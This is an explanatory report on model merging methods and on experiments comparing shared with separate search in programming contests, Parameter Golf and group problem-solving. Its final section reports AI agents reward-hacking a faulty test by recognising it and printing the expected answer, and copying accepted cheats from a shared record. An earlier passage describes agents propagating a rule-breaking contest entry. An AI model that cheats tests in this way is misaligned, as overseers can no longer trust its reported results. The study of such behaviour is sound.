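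Even moderate forgetting can cancel most of the advantage of successive rounds. In the chain of ten rounds with halving spreads, if further training sets a leader back by half the original spread on average, the second round adds 0.75, the third adds 0.13, and later rounds add almost nothing. The total is about 3.4, only slightly more than the 3.24 from a single round.

Improvements can also overlap. If two changes each fix half of a model's failures, together they fix three-quarters when their effects are independent, but only half when they fix the same failures. Some changes even interfere with each other. When He and colleagues added a penalty for long answers and a more tolerant answer checker to their simple recipe, the additions seemed to make the model explore less and perform worse, although both are common in other recipes.

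False gains add to the problem because each round starts from a weaker model than its score indicates. With a selection accuracy of 0.7, the winner of the first hundred attempts appears 3.6 spreads above the mean but is really about 1.8 above. A false gain from contamination can persist from round to round.

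## Merging separately trained models

When everyone in a round starts from the same winner, the community loses anything useful in the other attempts. Merging can recover some of it by combining the weights of several attempts, and it doesn't require their training data. According to Song and Zheng's *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), the merged model also takes no more compute to run than one of the original models.

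### Why the models need a common base

The simplest way to merge models is to average each weight across them. This often works for models fine-tuned from the same base, but it usually fails for models trained from different starting points, even if they have the same size and architecture.

The failure comes from the order of the units inside a model. A unit is a small step in the computation that turns its inputs into one number. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Song and Zheng note that a layer with n units has n! equivalent orderings, and nothing makes separate training runs arrive at the same one.

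Averaging the weights of two networks can destroy a function that both of them compute. In network A, unit 1 copies the first input, unit 2 copies the second, and the output is unit 1 minus unit 2. Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so its output is unit 2 minus unit 1. Both networks subtract the second input from the first. In the averaged network, each unit holds half the sum of the inputs and both output weights average to zero, so the output is zero for any inputs.

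Models fine-tuned from one base avoid this because they inherit its ordering, and each unit mostly keeps its old role. They also stay close together. Song and Zheng give a limit on how much averaging can hurt two trained models:

loss of the average − average of the two losses ≤ (M/8) · d²

The loss measures how badly a model predicts, d is the distance between the two sets of weights, and M is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change. Doubling d quadruples the possible damage from averaging the weights, but fine-tuning usually moves them only a little, so d is small. This damage is a worst case, and the averaged model can also predict better than either original.

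*TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier experiments on smaller networks, in which networks that shared part of their training could be averaged without losing accuracy, while averaging networks trained entirely separately caused a catastrophic drop. Researchers can sometimes make such a merge work by matching up the networks' units first, but this takes extra effort. A developer that releases a popular base model therefore also gives all its fine-tuners a common starting point for merging.

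### Three ways to combine updates

Most merging methods work with task vectors. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its base:

τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

where θ₀ stands for the base model's weights and θᵢ for those of fine-tune i. It has one entry for each weight, and the entry records how far fine-tuning moved that weight and in which direction.

Task arithmetic adds the task vectors to the base model:

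θ = θ₀ + λ · (α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ + … + αₖτₖ)

Each α sets how much of one model to use, and λ scales the whole update. If λ is 1 and the αs sum to 1, the result is a weighted average of the models. A negative α subtracts what a fine-tune has learned.

Suppose a model has only three weights, and two people fine-tune it. Their task vectors are (0.8, −0.5, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4, −0.1), and the average is (0.7, −0.05, 0). Both fine-tuning runs increased the first weight, so the merge keeps that change. They moved the second weight in opposite directions, so those changes nearly cancel.

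Yadav and colleagues designed TIES to deal with such conflicts. It begins by trimming each task vector, which means keeping the largest entries and setting the rest to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining entries and takes the sign of the total. Finally, it averages only the entries that have this sign:

τₚ = average of the trimmed entries for weight p whose sign matches the sign of their total

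and adds λ times the result to the base model.

If TIES keeps two entries of each vector in the example, the third weight does not change. For the second weight, −0.5 + 0.4 is negative, so TIES keeps the −0.5 and ignores the 0.4. With λ = 1, the merged update is (0.7, −0.5, 0). The merged model keeps the first model's full change to the second weight but loses whatever the other model learned through that weight. Yadav and colleagues found that models performed about as well when trimmed to the largest 20% of their changes.

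Model Stock takes a more cautious approach and moves the average back towards the base. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, give its formula as

θ = t · θ_avg + (1 − t) · θ₀, with t = k cos φ / (1 + (k − 1) cos φ)

where θ_avg is the average of the k models and φ is the average angle between their task vectors. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the example it is 0.39, which gives t = 0.56.

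| Method | Merged update |
|---|---|
| Averaging | (0.7, −0.05, 0) |
| TIES, keeping two entries of each | (0.7, −0.5, 0) |
| Model Stock | (0.39, −0.03, 0) |

A model merged from specialists in many tasks usually does worse on each task than the specialist for it. Yadav and colleagues fine-tuned copies of T5-Large, a Google language model, on separate tasks, and these specialists scored an average of 88.8% on their own tasks. Merging them into one model lowered the average to 59.6% with plain weight averaging and 76.9% with TIES.

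### How a merge can beat its parents

If a fine-tune's gain is proportional to how much of its task vector the merge keeps, an average of two models has half of each model's gain, so it can't beat the better parent at any single skill. A merge can beat the better parent only if the gain isn't proportional or the task needs more than one skill.

Many tasks need more than one skill. For example, a task might have two steps. One fine-tuned model succeeds at the first step 90% of the time and at the second 20% of the time, and a model from a separate lineage has the opposite strengths. If the steps succeed independently, each model completes the task 18% of the time. A merged model with the average of their success rates at each step, 55%, would complete the task about 30% of the time.

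In a chain of fine-tuning rounds, someone who wants a model with two skills has to train the second into a model that already has the first. Merging lets two groups train the skills at the same time, without knowing about each other, and a third person can combine their results later. Merging could combine the skills needed for dangerous tasks with several stages, such as the cyberattack in Goemans and colleagues' example.

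The person merging can also use larger coefficients. With both α's at 1, task arithmetic adds the two task vectors in full. The merged model may keep most of both gains if the fine-tunes made unrelated changes. If they interfere, the sum can damage the model, and larger coefficients make the damage worse.

Averaging can also cancel errors that the parent models don't share, which can improve even a single skill. The effect depends on how similar the parents are.

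### How similarity limits the gain

Suppose that k models make errors with variance 1, and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The average of their errors has variance

(k + k(k − 1)ρ) / k² = ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

This is another form of the survey formula for correlated results, so adding models shrinks only the individual part, (1 − ρ)/k. With ρ = 0.5, six models reduce the variance to 0.58, close to the limit of 0.5. With ρ = 0.9, even an unlimited number of models would remove only a tenth of the variance.

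This is an analogy, because averaging weights differs from averaging answers, but it shows why merging near-copies achieves little. If ten people fine-tune models on the same dataset, all ten models inherit its gaps, and merging the models won't fill those gaps.

The same formula applies exactly to the lengths of task vectors. If k task vectors have length 1 and the cosine between any two is ρ, their average has squared length ρ + (1 − ρ)/k. Model Stock's t is ρ divided by this quantity, which is the share of the squared length that comes from what the models have in common. Model Stock therefore moves far from the base only when the fine-tuned models' task vectors point in largely the same direction.

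Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured how quickly the benefit runs out. They trained nine specialists from each of several Qwen2.5 models, covering five areas of mathematics, three sciences and programming. Across 10,866 models, the average loss after merging k specialists was close to

L∞ + A/(k + b)

where L∞ is a floor that more specialists can't lower, A is the size of the removable part, and b is a small correction. Merging six specialists gave over 90% of the improvement available from nine. Scores on ordinary benchmarks were noisier and levelled off even sooner, after about three.

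Their theory also explains why the similarity of the task vectors matters. Averaging k task vectors reduces their random variation in proportion to 1/k, and on a curved loss surface, less variation means a lower loss. The removable part, A, therefore depends on how much the task vectors differ. If they are all the same, A is zero and merging has no benefit.

Merges of many models also differ less from one another than merges of a few. With 32-billion-parameter models, the gap in loss between the best and worst orders of adding specialists fell from about 0.086 with one specialist to 0.015 with eight. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because any two sets of eight drawn from nine specialists share at least seven. Still, someone looking for an exceptional merge is probably more likely to find one among combinations of two or three models.

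A community that merges models benefits from having varied ones. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) describes a merging program that deliberately keeps a diverse set of good models, because these are better suited to merging. A slightly weaker model with an unusual skill may be more useful to merge than another copy of the top-ranked model.

### Random merges of public models

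Wang and colleagues mostly merged specialists that they had trained themselves under controlled conditions. Hitit and colleagues instead merged models that people had published. They chose twelve public fine-tunes of each of four base models, two Llama and two Qwen3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. These included models for mathematics, medicine, finance, Italian and controlling household devices, and several whose makers had removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. For each base model, the researchers merged 15 random sets of two, four, six, eight and ten fine-tunes, and also all twelve. They tried six merging methods and scored every result on sixteen standard benchmarks.

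Only task arithmetic gained reliably. The table gives its results averaged over the four base models.

| Fine-tunes merged | Share of merges that beat the base | Average change from the base, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 25% | −1.11 |
| 2 | 49% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 |
| 6 | 100% | +0.74 |
| 8 | 100% | +0.87 |
| 10 | 100% | +0.93 |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 |

Merging improved scores, though usually by less than one point, even when most of the individual fine-tunes were worse than their base on these general tests.

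The cosines between the task vectors were close to zero, which explains why the gains were so small. Hitit and colleagues used a popular toolkit, mergekit, with a setting that divides the combined update by the sum of the coefficients, so their task arithmetic averaged the updates. Averaging twelve task vectors of equal length at right angles keeps a twelfth of each and produces an update 29% as long as any one of them, so the merged model stays near the base. When the researchers turned the setting off and added the updates in full, accuracy fell quickly as they increased the scale.

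The other methods had little chance to show a benefit here. Because the cosines were near zero, Model Stock's t was too, and the method returned almost the base model. TIES lost accuracy steadily as its scale λ increased, so Hitit and colleagues set λ to 0.1, which also left the base model almost unchanged. With all twelve fine-tunes, both methods gained only 0.13 points on average. Two newer methods that rearrange the main directions of the updates lost 2.4 and 5.4 points.

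Hitit and colleagues also report that task arithmetic beat the best individual fine-tune for three of the four base models, but this comparison is hard to trust because, in their results, 75% of the individual Qwen3-4B fine-tunes scored higher than the one listed as best. The other three base models have the same problem to a lesser degree. For Llama 3.1 8B, which had an unusually strong fine-tune, no merge of four or more models matched even the listed best.

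In a smaller experiment, the researchers merged three mathematics and three medical fine-tunes of each Qwen3 model. With task arithmetic, a merge of all six did about as well in each field as a merge of only that field's three. This supports the idea that people can combine gains from separate lineages. However, the experiment compared merges only with other merges, not with the best of the individual fine-tunes that went into them.

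The main study reports average results for merging random sets of models, which are useful to someone with a collection of unrelated fine-tunes. People in a merging community choose parent models for a reason, adjust how much of each to use, and keep the best of many attempts. The study doesn't test this process, and its averages hide the few good merges.

Selection alone would add only a modest gain, according to a rough estimate from the study's figures. For Llama 3.2 3B, 80% of the random sets of four beat the base, and the average gain was 0.39 points. If the gains follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.46 points. The best of all 495 possible sets of four would then be at most about 1.8 points above the base, several times the average gain, and overlap between the sets would lower this somewhat. Getting much more would require better-matched parents, better coefficients,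 or a task that needs the parents' separate skills.

### Searching for a good merge

Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, tried all of these. They wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese, so they chose three fine-tunes of Mistral-7B as parents. One was good at Japanese, and the other two, WizardMath and Abel, were good at mathematics in English.

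An evolutionary search set the coefficients. It tries a batch of settings, building and testing a merged model for each, then draws the next batch closer to the settings that scored best. The merging method was TIES combined with DARE, which randomly sets a share p of each task vector's entries to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p to compensate.

The search ran for 1,000 trials, each scored on 1,069 grade-school math problems from GSM8K, translated into Japanese. The researchers had first considered using GSM8K's training problems, but the parent models had already trained on these, so the scores were a poor guide. The final test used 250 other problems that were not used in the search. An answer counted only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese.

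| Model | Score on the 250 problems |
|---|---|
| Best parent (Abel) | 30.0% |
| TIES with standard settings | 4.4% |
| DARE and TIES with standard settings | 35.2% |
| Best result from fine-tuning a parent on the 1,069 problems | 43.2% |
| Searched merge | 52.0% |
| Searched merge with extra layers | 55.2% |

The merge found by search beat its best parent by 22 points, far more than chance could explain with 250 problems. Merges of the same three parents scored 4.4% or 52.0%, depending on the method and settings. Anyone who tried only one standard recipe could have concluded that these models don't merge well.

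The result is a good example of joining separate skills, but it isn't evidence of stronger mathematics. WizardMath scores 83.2% on GSM8K in English but scored only 18.4% on the Japanese problems, because it lacked the language. The merge made more of its existing mathematical ability usable in Japanese. The best coefficients added up to nearly 2, so the merge kept much more of each parent than plain averaging would have.

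Fine-tuning on the same 1,069 problems worked less well than merging and often damaged the models' general Japanese. The comparison is limited by the small number of examples, and a larger Japanese mathematics dataset might have reversed the result. But merging is most useful when there is no large dataset for the exact combination of skills wanted, which is often the case for outsiders.

The search also worked with some badly chosen parent models. A slightly different version scored 50.0%, and adding four irrelevant models, such as one for German and one for medicine, lowered the score only to 48.4%. Adding eight lowered it to 40.8%. In a second experiment, with 13-billion-parameter models, the merge scored 31.2%, compared with 13.2% for the better parent.

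The version with extra layers used another technique, which leaves the weights unchanged and runs the input through layers from different models in turn. In principle the models don't need a common base, but this technique was harder to get right, and Akiba and colleagues suspect that long fine-tuning makes layers from different models less compatible.

Searching costs more than a single merge. A thousand trials on 1,069 problems means over a million answers.

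*Model Merging* (2026) attributes evolutionary merging's heavy use of compute to this repeated testing and describes a way to reduce that compute drastically. According to Sakana AI (2024), the company behind Akiba and colleagues' work, open-source packages including mergekit have added the search method, and users have published many models made with it.

A search can also favour one skill at the expense of others. *EvoGM* (2026) compares two search methods for merging 20 image classifiers, using separate images for the search and the final test. The two merged models had almost the same average score, 62.7% and 63.6%. But on photographs of house numbers, one scored 90% and the other 46%, and the lower scorer was 20 points ahead at recognising car models. Someone who cares about only one dangerous skill can direct the search at that skill and accept losses in the others.

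Merging still depends on what the parent models can do. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Family*, acknowledge that their merging method can't supply a skill that both parents lack. *Model Merging to Evolution* (2026) tries to get around this by making small random changes to a merged model and keeping those that help. This can produce models that no mixture of the parents could, which makes the method closer to further training than to merging.

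### Do merges beat their best parent on new problems?

Akiba and colleagues' merged model clearly outperformed its parents, but those parents had very different skills. The evidence that merging improves on the parents is weaker when they are already good at the same thing.

*Darwin Family* describes a search that also uses measurements of which parts of each parent matter most for reasoning. Its main example merges Qwen3.5-27B with a version of the same model fine-tuned on reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.6. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the parents scored 85.5% and 86.2%, and the merge scored 86.9%. With so few questions, the merge beat the better parent by only one to two questions. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the merge scored 77.6%, below the better parent's 78.2%.

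The merge did beat both parents on the other seven benchmarks, by up to 3.9 points. But the developers, who work for a company that publishes these models, chose the final version by its performance on reasoning benchmarks and don't describe a separate set of questions for the final comparison. Some of the small leads may therefore come from selection. The search took about five hours on one graphics processor, so even a small real gain would require little compute. The family also includes merges of earlier merges, up to a third generation.

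A merged model from Nvidia also won the second AI Mathematical Olympiad progress prize, a major competition in which models had to solve 50 difficult problems that had never appeared online. The model answered 34 correctly, according to *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (Moshkov, Hanley and colleagues, 2025).

The team first trained a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters to reason in words, then briefly fine-tuned it to run short programs as part of its reasoning. They made the final model by averaging the weights of the two versions, counting the earlier one for 30% and the later one for 70%. They tried several merging methods, and this simple average worked best.

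| Model | Correct on 256 recent competition problems | Average length of an answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 62.9% | 11,203 |
| Reasoning with programs | 66.8% | 15,834 |
| Merge | 69.1% | 12,489 |

The merged model scored 2.3 points higher than its best parent, a difference of about six problems. If one model was right and the other wrong on 10% of the problems, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The shorter answers are a more convincing benefit, which mattered because the competition allowed only five hours on limited hardware.

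One parent of this merge was a fine-tune of the other, so the merge did not join separate lineages. Taking 70% of the later model and 30% of the earlier one is the same as undoing 30% of the change made by the last round of fine-tuning. Merging can therefore correct fine-tuning that went too far, which is useful to a single developer as well as to a community.

Moshkov and colleagues give no score for either parent on the 50 unpublished problems, so it is unclear how much the merge contributed to the win. Results on their own test problems didn't reliably predict competition scores. Towards the end, a newer model did much better on those problems, but they never got a high competition score with it.

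## Experiments that compare shared with separate search

The most direct test of whether sharing helps would be to give the same base model to several large groups, let members of half the groups see each other's models and recipes, and compare the best results. Nobody appears to have done this with fine-tuning. The closest evidence comes from programming contests, a contest to train very small language models, and experiments on how groups solve problems. In most of these, people could copy a good result in seconds and had a reliable test of which result was best. People who fine-tune released models can copy just as easily, but their scores are less reliable for identifying the best model.

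### One problem under three sets of rules

*“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) reports the experiment that came closest to the ideal. On the contest site TopCoder, Boudreau and Lakhani randomly divided 733 mathematicians, programmers and scientists into three groups and gave them two weeks to solve a problem from Harvard Medical School. The task was to write a program that identifies the gene segments that make up each of 100,000 genetic sequences. An automatic test scored the programs on accuracy and speed.

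In the separate group, people saw each other's scores but not each other's programs. In the open group, anyone could read a program as soon as its author submitted it. The mixed group followed the separate group's rules for the first week. All of that week's programs were then released, and the group switched to the open group's rules.

| | Separate | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
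| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Final score that a tenth of submitters beat | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

The open group found the best program despite making the fewest submissions. If submissions were independent draws from one normal distribution, going from 319 to 99 would lower the expected best score by about 0.4 standard deviations. Of the 33 people in the open group who submitted anything, 30 opened other people's programs, and they looked at 34 each on average. Members of the open group reported working an average of 10 hours each, against 14 in the separate group. If those who skipped the survey worked as long as those who answered it, the open group's submitters worked about 330 hours in total and the separate group's about 650.

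Sharing raised only the top scores, which are the ones that matter for the best attempt, and did not improve the median.

Sharing also narrowed the search, apparently by steering people away from weak approaches. Boudreau and Lakhani ranked each approach by the best score anyone achieved with it, and every program in the open group used an approach from the top half. This ranking favours the open group somewhat, because people who keep refining an approach raise its best score.

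Each group had $1,000 a week in prizes, but the rules for dividing it differed. In the separate group, all of it went to the people who wrote the five best programs. In the open group, those winners got half, and the other half went to people whose earlier programs the winners said they had used. The experiment therefore tested sharing together with a payment for being useful to others, which an ordinary leaderboard doesn't offer.

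A more serious weakness is that each set of rules had only one group. One brilliant person can determine a group's best score, and nobody knows how often the same result would recur. If the rules made no difference, the best scores would still come out in the order separate, mixed, open one time in six. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that the open group's success doesn't generalise, because early sharing might lead everyone to settle on a poor approach when a problem has many tempting dead ends. They are more confident in the trade-off behind the result, which is that early sharing makes reuse easier but reduces effort and variety.

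### Tweaks and leaps

The software company MathWorks ran contests with similar open rules from 1998 to 2012, and these provide many groups instead of one. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analysed 47,967 entries to 19 of them. Each contest lasted a week and posed a problem too hard to solve exactly in that time, so there was always room for a better program. Once an entry had run, everyone could see its score and its MATLAB code. Winners received token prizes such as a T-shirt.

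On average, the best program in a contest scored 40 times better than the first. People achieved this mostly by copying the leader. Half of all entries were more than 90% similar to the entry leading at the time, and at least half the lines were new in fewer than 4% of entries. In the opening phase of the later contests, when people could see only their own work, most entries had little in common, so the similarity did not come simply from everyone having the same problem.

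Miu and colleagues call a small modification of the leader a tweak and a largely new program a leap. There were two or three tweaks for every leap among all entries, but 16 for every leap among entries that took the lead. A tweak was therefore five to eight times as likely as a leap to take the lead. Leaps usually failed, sometimes spectacularly, but a successful leap improved the leading score about eleven times as much as a successful tweak.

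Combining these averages makes leaps look better than the 16-to-1 ratio does. Leaps were about 6% of new leaders but made about 40% of the total improvement. Even counting all the failures, an attempted leap added somewhat more to the leading score on average than an attempted tweak. The estimate is rough, because the size of the improvements varied enormously and a leap presumably takes longer to write. Still, it suggests that a community in which everyone modifies the current leader misses a lot of improvement. The arithmetic of successive rounds also leaves out leaps, since it starts every attempt in a round from the leader.

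The variety of code fell over the course of a contest as people converged on similar programs, but copying also combined many people's ideas. Although an entry drew directly on only about three recent entries, its lines could be traced back to an average of 49 earlier ones. Entries that took the lead contained code originally written by an average of 19 people. A long chain of copying can therefore pool the work of a whole community even if each person copies from only a few others.

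These contests had no groups that worked separately throughout, so they can't show how well the same people would have done alone. Programs are also easier to combine than fine-tuned models, because a contestant can read someone's code, see which lines help and take only those. It is harder to pick out the useful parts of a model's weights.

### Parameter Golf

OpenAI's 2026 Parameter Golf contest was closer to fine-tuning, because contestants looked for better ways to train a language model. However, they trained a small model from scratch, so there was no base model with hidden abilities to bring out. The model and its training code had to fit into 16 megabytes, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100 processors. Entries were scored in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower was better.

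OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 people in eight weeks. But OpenAI's official terms give the contest dates as 18 March to 30 April, which is just over six weeks. The eight weeks may run to 12 May, when OpenAI published its account of the contest. The organisers also accepted entries for a day after the official end.

In *Parameter Golf*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) traced the record score through 2,037 submissions. OpenAI's starting model scored 1.2244. The record fell to about 1.119 in the first five days, to 1.064 over the next month and to 1.058 in the last week. After a final audit of late entries, it stood at 1.0565, an improvement of almost 14% over the starting model. More than 60% of that improvement came in the first five days. Calculated gains from successive rounds shrink in much the same way, although the phases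 here differed in length and number of entries.

Hardly any single technique improved the score by more than 1%, so most of the total improvement came from combining techniques. By the end of the first phase, people had settled on a common set, and nearly all later entries built on it. Paudel and Sheshappanavar compared entries with and without each of 84 techniques. Most techniques looked useful across the whole contest, but their advantage shrank when the comparison included only strong entries. One reason is that techniques found late in the contest look better than they are, because they appear only in entries that already have everything found earlier.

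The only technique that kept a clear advantage among strong entries was mixing the model's predictions with those of an n-gram model, a much older method that predicts the next piece of text by counting short sequences. Paudel and Sheshappanavar suggest that this helps because the two methods capture different information. If so, this is another case where variety is most valuable when everyone already shares the same good recipe.

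OpenAI reports that participants built on each other's entries. One early success combined the gains of at least two previous entries and then made a deeper model work, and many other submissions were small changes to the top entries. The vast majority of submitters mentioned using AI coding agents, which made copying and testing easier. But when an entry broke the rules and scored unusually well, other people's agents sometimes copied the idea and kept building on it. OpenAI could contain this because it reproduced every entry on the main leaderboard itself and built an AI tool to flag suspicious submissions for human review.

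A record in the contest could draw on several earlier entries, although the list of records looks like a single chain. CodeSOTA's *How do we minimize language-model BPB under a 16 MB artifact budget?* traces the declared parents of two records from the middle of the contest. The one that scored 1.0798 had one declared predecessor. The one that scored 1.0734 had a different predecessor and also took in work from two other entries. It combined improvements from several lines of work, much as a merged model does, except that people combined code and settings and then trained again.

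The final record shows how reusing a recipe differs from reusing weights. *Update leaderboard with May 1 audited rows* (cocohearts, 2026), the public discussion of the final audit, contains most of the record's history. A contestant called codemath3000 filed the winning entry 11 minutes before the deadline, using the exact training script from an entry that had appeared 26 minutes earlier. The earlier entry scored 1.05670, but the organisers excluded it after another user pointed out that its training data seemed to include 80% of the documents used for scoring. The winning entry ran the same script on clean data, with one compression setting changed, and scored 1.05651.

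Reusing the script instead of the weights kept the real improvements without the contamination, so people who find that a strong fine-tune is contaminated can often still learn from its recipe.

Another contestant also objected that codemath3000 had picked a winner after the fact, by filing six variants and closing five once the results were in. codemath3000 replied that the six were a small planned test of two known settings on two starting points, and that there was no time left to run them before the deadline. The organisers accepted the entry. The stakes were small, since the last step improved on its parent's reported score by only 0.0002.

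### AI agents with and without a shared record

No one in Parameter Golf was barred from sharing, so the contest alone can't show how much sharing contributed. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison, in which AI agents worked on the same task under four arrangements. Each arrangement had 200 trials and started from a public recipe that scored 1.0810. In each trial, an agent proposed a change, edited the training code and got back a score or an error. In three of the arrangements, agents could also read a record of the changes, scores and failures from earlier trials.

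| Arrangement | Best score | Gain over the starting recipe | Trials that improved the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record of earlier trials | 1.0774 | 0.0036 | 3 |
| One general agent with the record | 1.0754 | 0.0056 | 14 |
| Ten general agents sharing the record | 1.0745 | 0.0065 | 10 |
| Ten specialists sharing the record | 1.0731 | 0.0079 | 16 |

With the record, the same number of trials produced between 1.6 and 2.2 times the gain. Even the single agent beat the arrangement without a record, so a good part of the benefit comes from building on earlier results, which a developer working alone can also do.

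The specialists did best. Ning and colleagues told each one to work on a different part of the recipe, such as the optimiser or the compression, to stop the agents from repeatedly editing the most obvious setting. More trials mattered much less than the record did. When the specialists continued to 900 trials, their best score improved only from 1.0731 to 1.0722.

Each arrangement was run only once, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The three arrangements with a record differ by up to 0.0023, and the worst of them beats the arrangement without one by 0.0020. If the record made no difference, the arrangement without one would still come last a quarter of the time. Repeated testing on the same text may also have made all four results look better than they are.

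This experiment is probably the closest evidence on sharing to what outsiders will do with a released model. Outsiders will increasingly have agents search for a fine-tuning recipe, with or without seeing what others have tried. The main difference is that the agents in this experiment were refining a recipe that many people had already improved, so there was little left to find. People in the contest took the record from the same starting point of 1.0810 to 1.0565, nearly three times the gain that the specialists made in 900 trials, though with far more contributors.

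### Dense and sparse networks

A shared record or a public leaderboard shows everyone the current best result at once. Researchers who study group problem-solving disagree about whether this is too much sharing. They usually compare dense networks, in which a good solution spreads quickly to everyone, with sparse ones, in which it passes slowly from neighbour to neighbour.

In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, Lazer and Friedman simulated people who work on a complex problem and copy others who are doing better. Densely connected groups did better at first but worse in the long run, because sparsely connected groups searched more thoroughly. Suppose fine-tuning recipe A scores 45% at once but can never pass 50%, while recipe B starts at 40% and would reach 60% after three rounds of work. If everyone switches to A after the first round, the community gets no further than 50%. The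 break-even point for successive rounds doesn't account for this danger, because it is based on the assumption that the best model so far is also the best one to build on.

In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) found the opposite with real people. They ran 256 web experiments in which groups of 16 searched a two-dimensional landscape for high points, and groups in dense networks did better.

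Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, used a task closer to machine learning. They recruited 180 data scientists and statisticians to choose which variables to include in a statistical model, for example to predict a company's weekly sales. One problem had 14 possible variables, which allow 16,384 combinations. In each of 15 rounds, a person could add or remove one variable, or copy a better solution from someone else. People in dense groups saw the four best solutions in the whole group, while people in sparse groups saw the solutions of four neighbours.

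The two groups in each of the eight pairs had the same problem and the same starting solutions. The sparse group found the better solution every time, by 20% on average. If density made no difference, one kind of group would win all eight pairs only once in 128 times. Only sparse groups found the best possible solution, in four of the eight trials. After the first round, the dense groups' solutions were 69% better on average, but their members then gathered around a few moderately good solutions. People in both kinds of group tried new solutions equally often, but those in the sparse groups built on more varied solutions.

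This is better evidence than a single pair of groups would give, but the experiment's rules made it easy to get stuck. People could change only one variable at a time, and the software undid any change that made things worse. Copying also erased the copier's own solution. Someone fine-tuning a model can change the data, method and settings together, and copying the leader on Hugging Face doesn't delete the neglected recipes, so a community can go back to them if somebody thinks to.

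How people copy may explain the disagreement. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, showed in simulations that either dense or sparse networks can perform better, depending on the strategy people use to learn from each other.

*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) reports worse results for plain copying. In its simulations, groups whose members only copied better performers often did worse than people working independently. Dense networks did better when members also collaborated, which here means using their different perspectives to find solutions they could not otherwise reach. The most successful groups collaborated first and copied later, and a single round of collaboration before the copying was enough to put a fully connected group ahead of a sparse one.

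Merging models or combining recipes is closer to collaboration in this sense than to copying. The effect of a leaderboard therefore depends largely on whether it leads people to combine the best entries or only to adjust the top one. Waiting before sharing is less clearly useful by itself. In Boudreau and Lakhani's experiment, the mixed group worked separately for a week before sharing. It had the highest median score, but its best program was worse than the open group's.

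Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015, *Facts and Figuring*) found in an experiment with 16-person networks that tightly clustered groups gathered more varied information but came up with less varied theories to explain it. By analogy, close contact among fine-tuners might help them find datasets and software faults but make them less likely to try a really different recipe.

### Copying without checking

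A shared recipe may not work for the person who receives it. For example, a learning rate that suits one dataset may ruin training on another. *From Individual to Social Imitation* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) studies this problem in a simulation of 100 firms. Each firm has a set of yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depends on some of the others. A firm improves its choices one at a time until no single change helps. It can then copy some of a successful neighbour's choices, or take a combination from a shared catalogue of combinations that recur among the ten best firms.

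Firms that copied a neighbour did better than firms that copied no one. The catalogue added nothing when firms applied its combinations without checking them. It helped when a firm looked at five combinations, worked out how each would fit with its existing choices, and adopted the best one only if it was an improvement. On the hardest problems, this improved the best solution found by a further 42% to 93% of the gain that ordinary copying had brought over working alone. Firms that checked parts of a single neighbour's choices did about as well, so the checking mattered more than the catalogue. The catalogue became more useful as problems got larger, because one neighbour has a limited number of choices worth copying.

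In the simulation, a firm whose estimates had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values got about four-fifths of the full benefit of checking. With a correlation of 0.5 it got about half, and with no correlation almost nothing. Firms that didn't check gained nothing from other firms' checking. Selection accuracy similarly limits the gain from a leaderboard.

Almirall and Tucci say that their model doesn't represent the AI industry, and it leaves out fine-tuners' option to download a whole model, which gives them its abilities intact without their having to check that the parts fit together. But when simulated firms copied their best neighbour completely, they all became alike, and the best solution any of them found was worse than with partial copying.

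Checking is harder when the test is faulty, and sharing can then spread a false improvement faster than a real one. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured how cheating spreads among AI agents in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that each had one wrong test, which correct code failed. Code could pass that test only by cheating, for example by recognising the test and printing the expected answer, and the instructions forbade this.

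Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. When a team's shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats in one experiment, about a third of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated. Vaid suggests that agents cheat after seeing a cheat because acceptance signals permission and because the record shows a working method for passing a test that honest code can't pass.

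Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model in the experiments became more likely to cheat. Seeing an accepted cheat made an agent more likely to cheat on the next problem in the same conversation, but most of the difference disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

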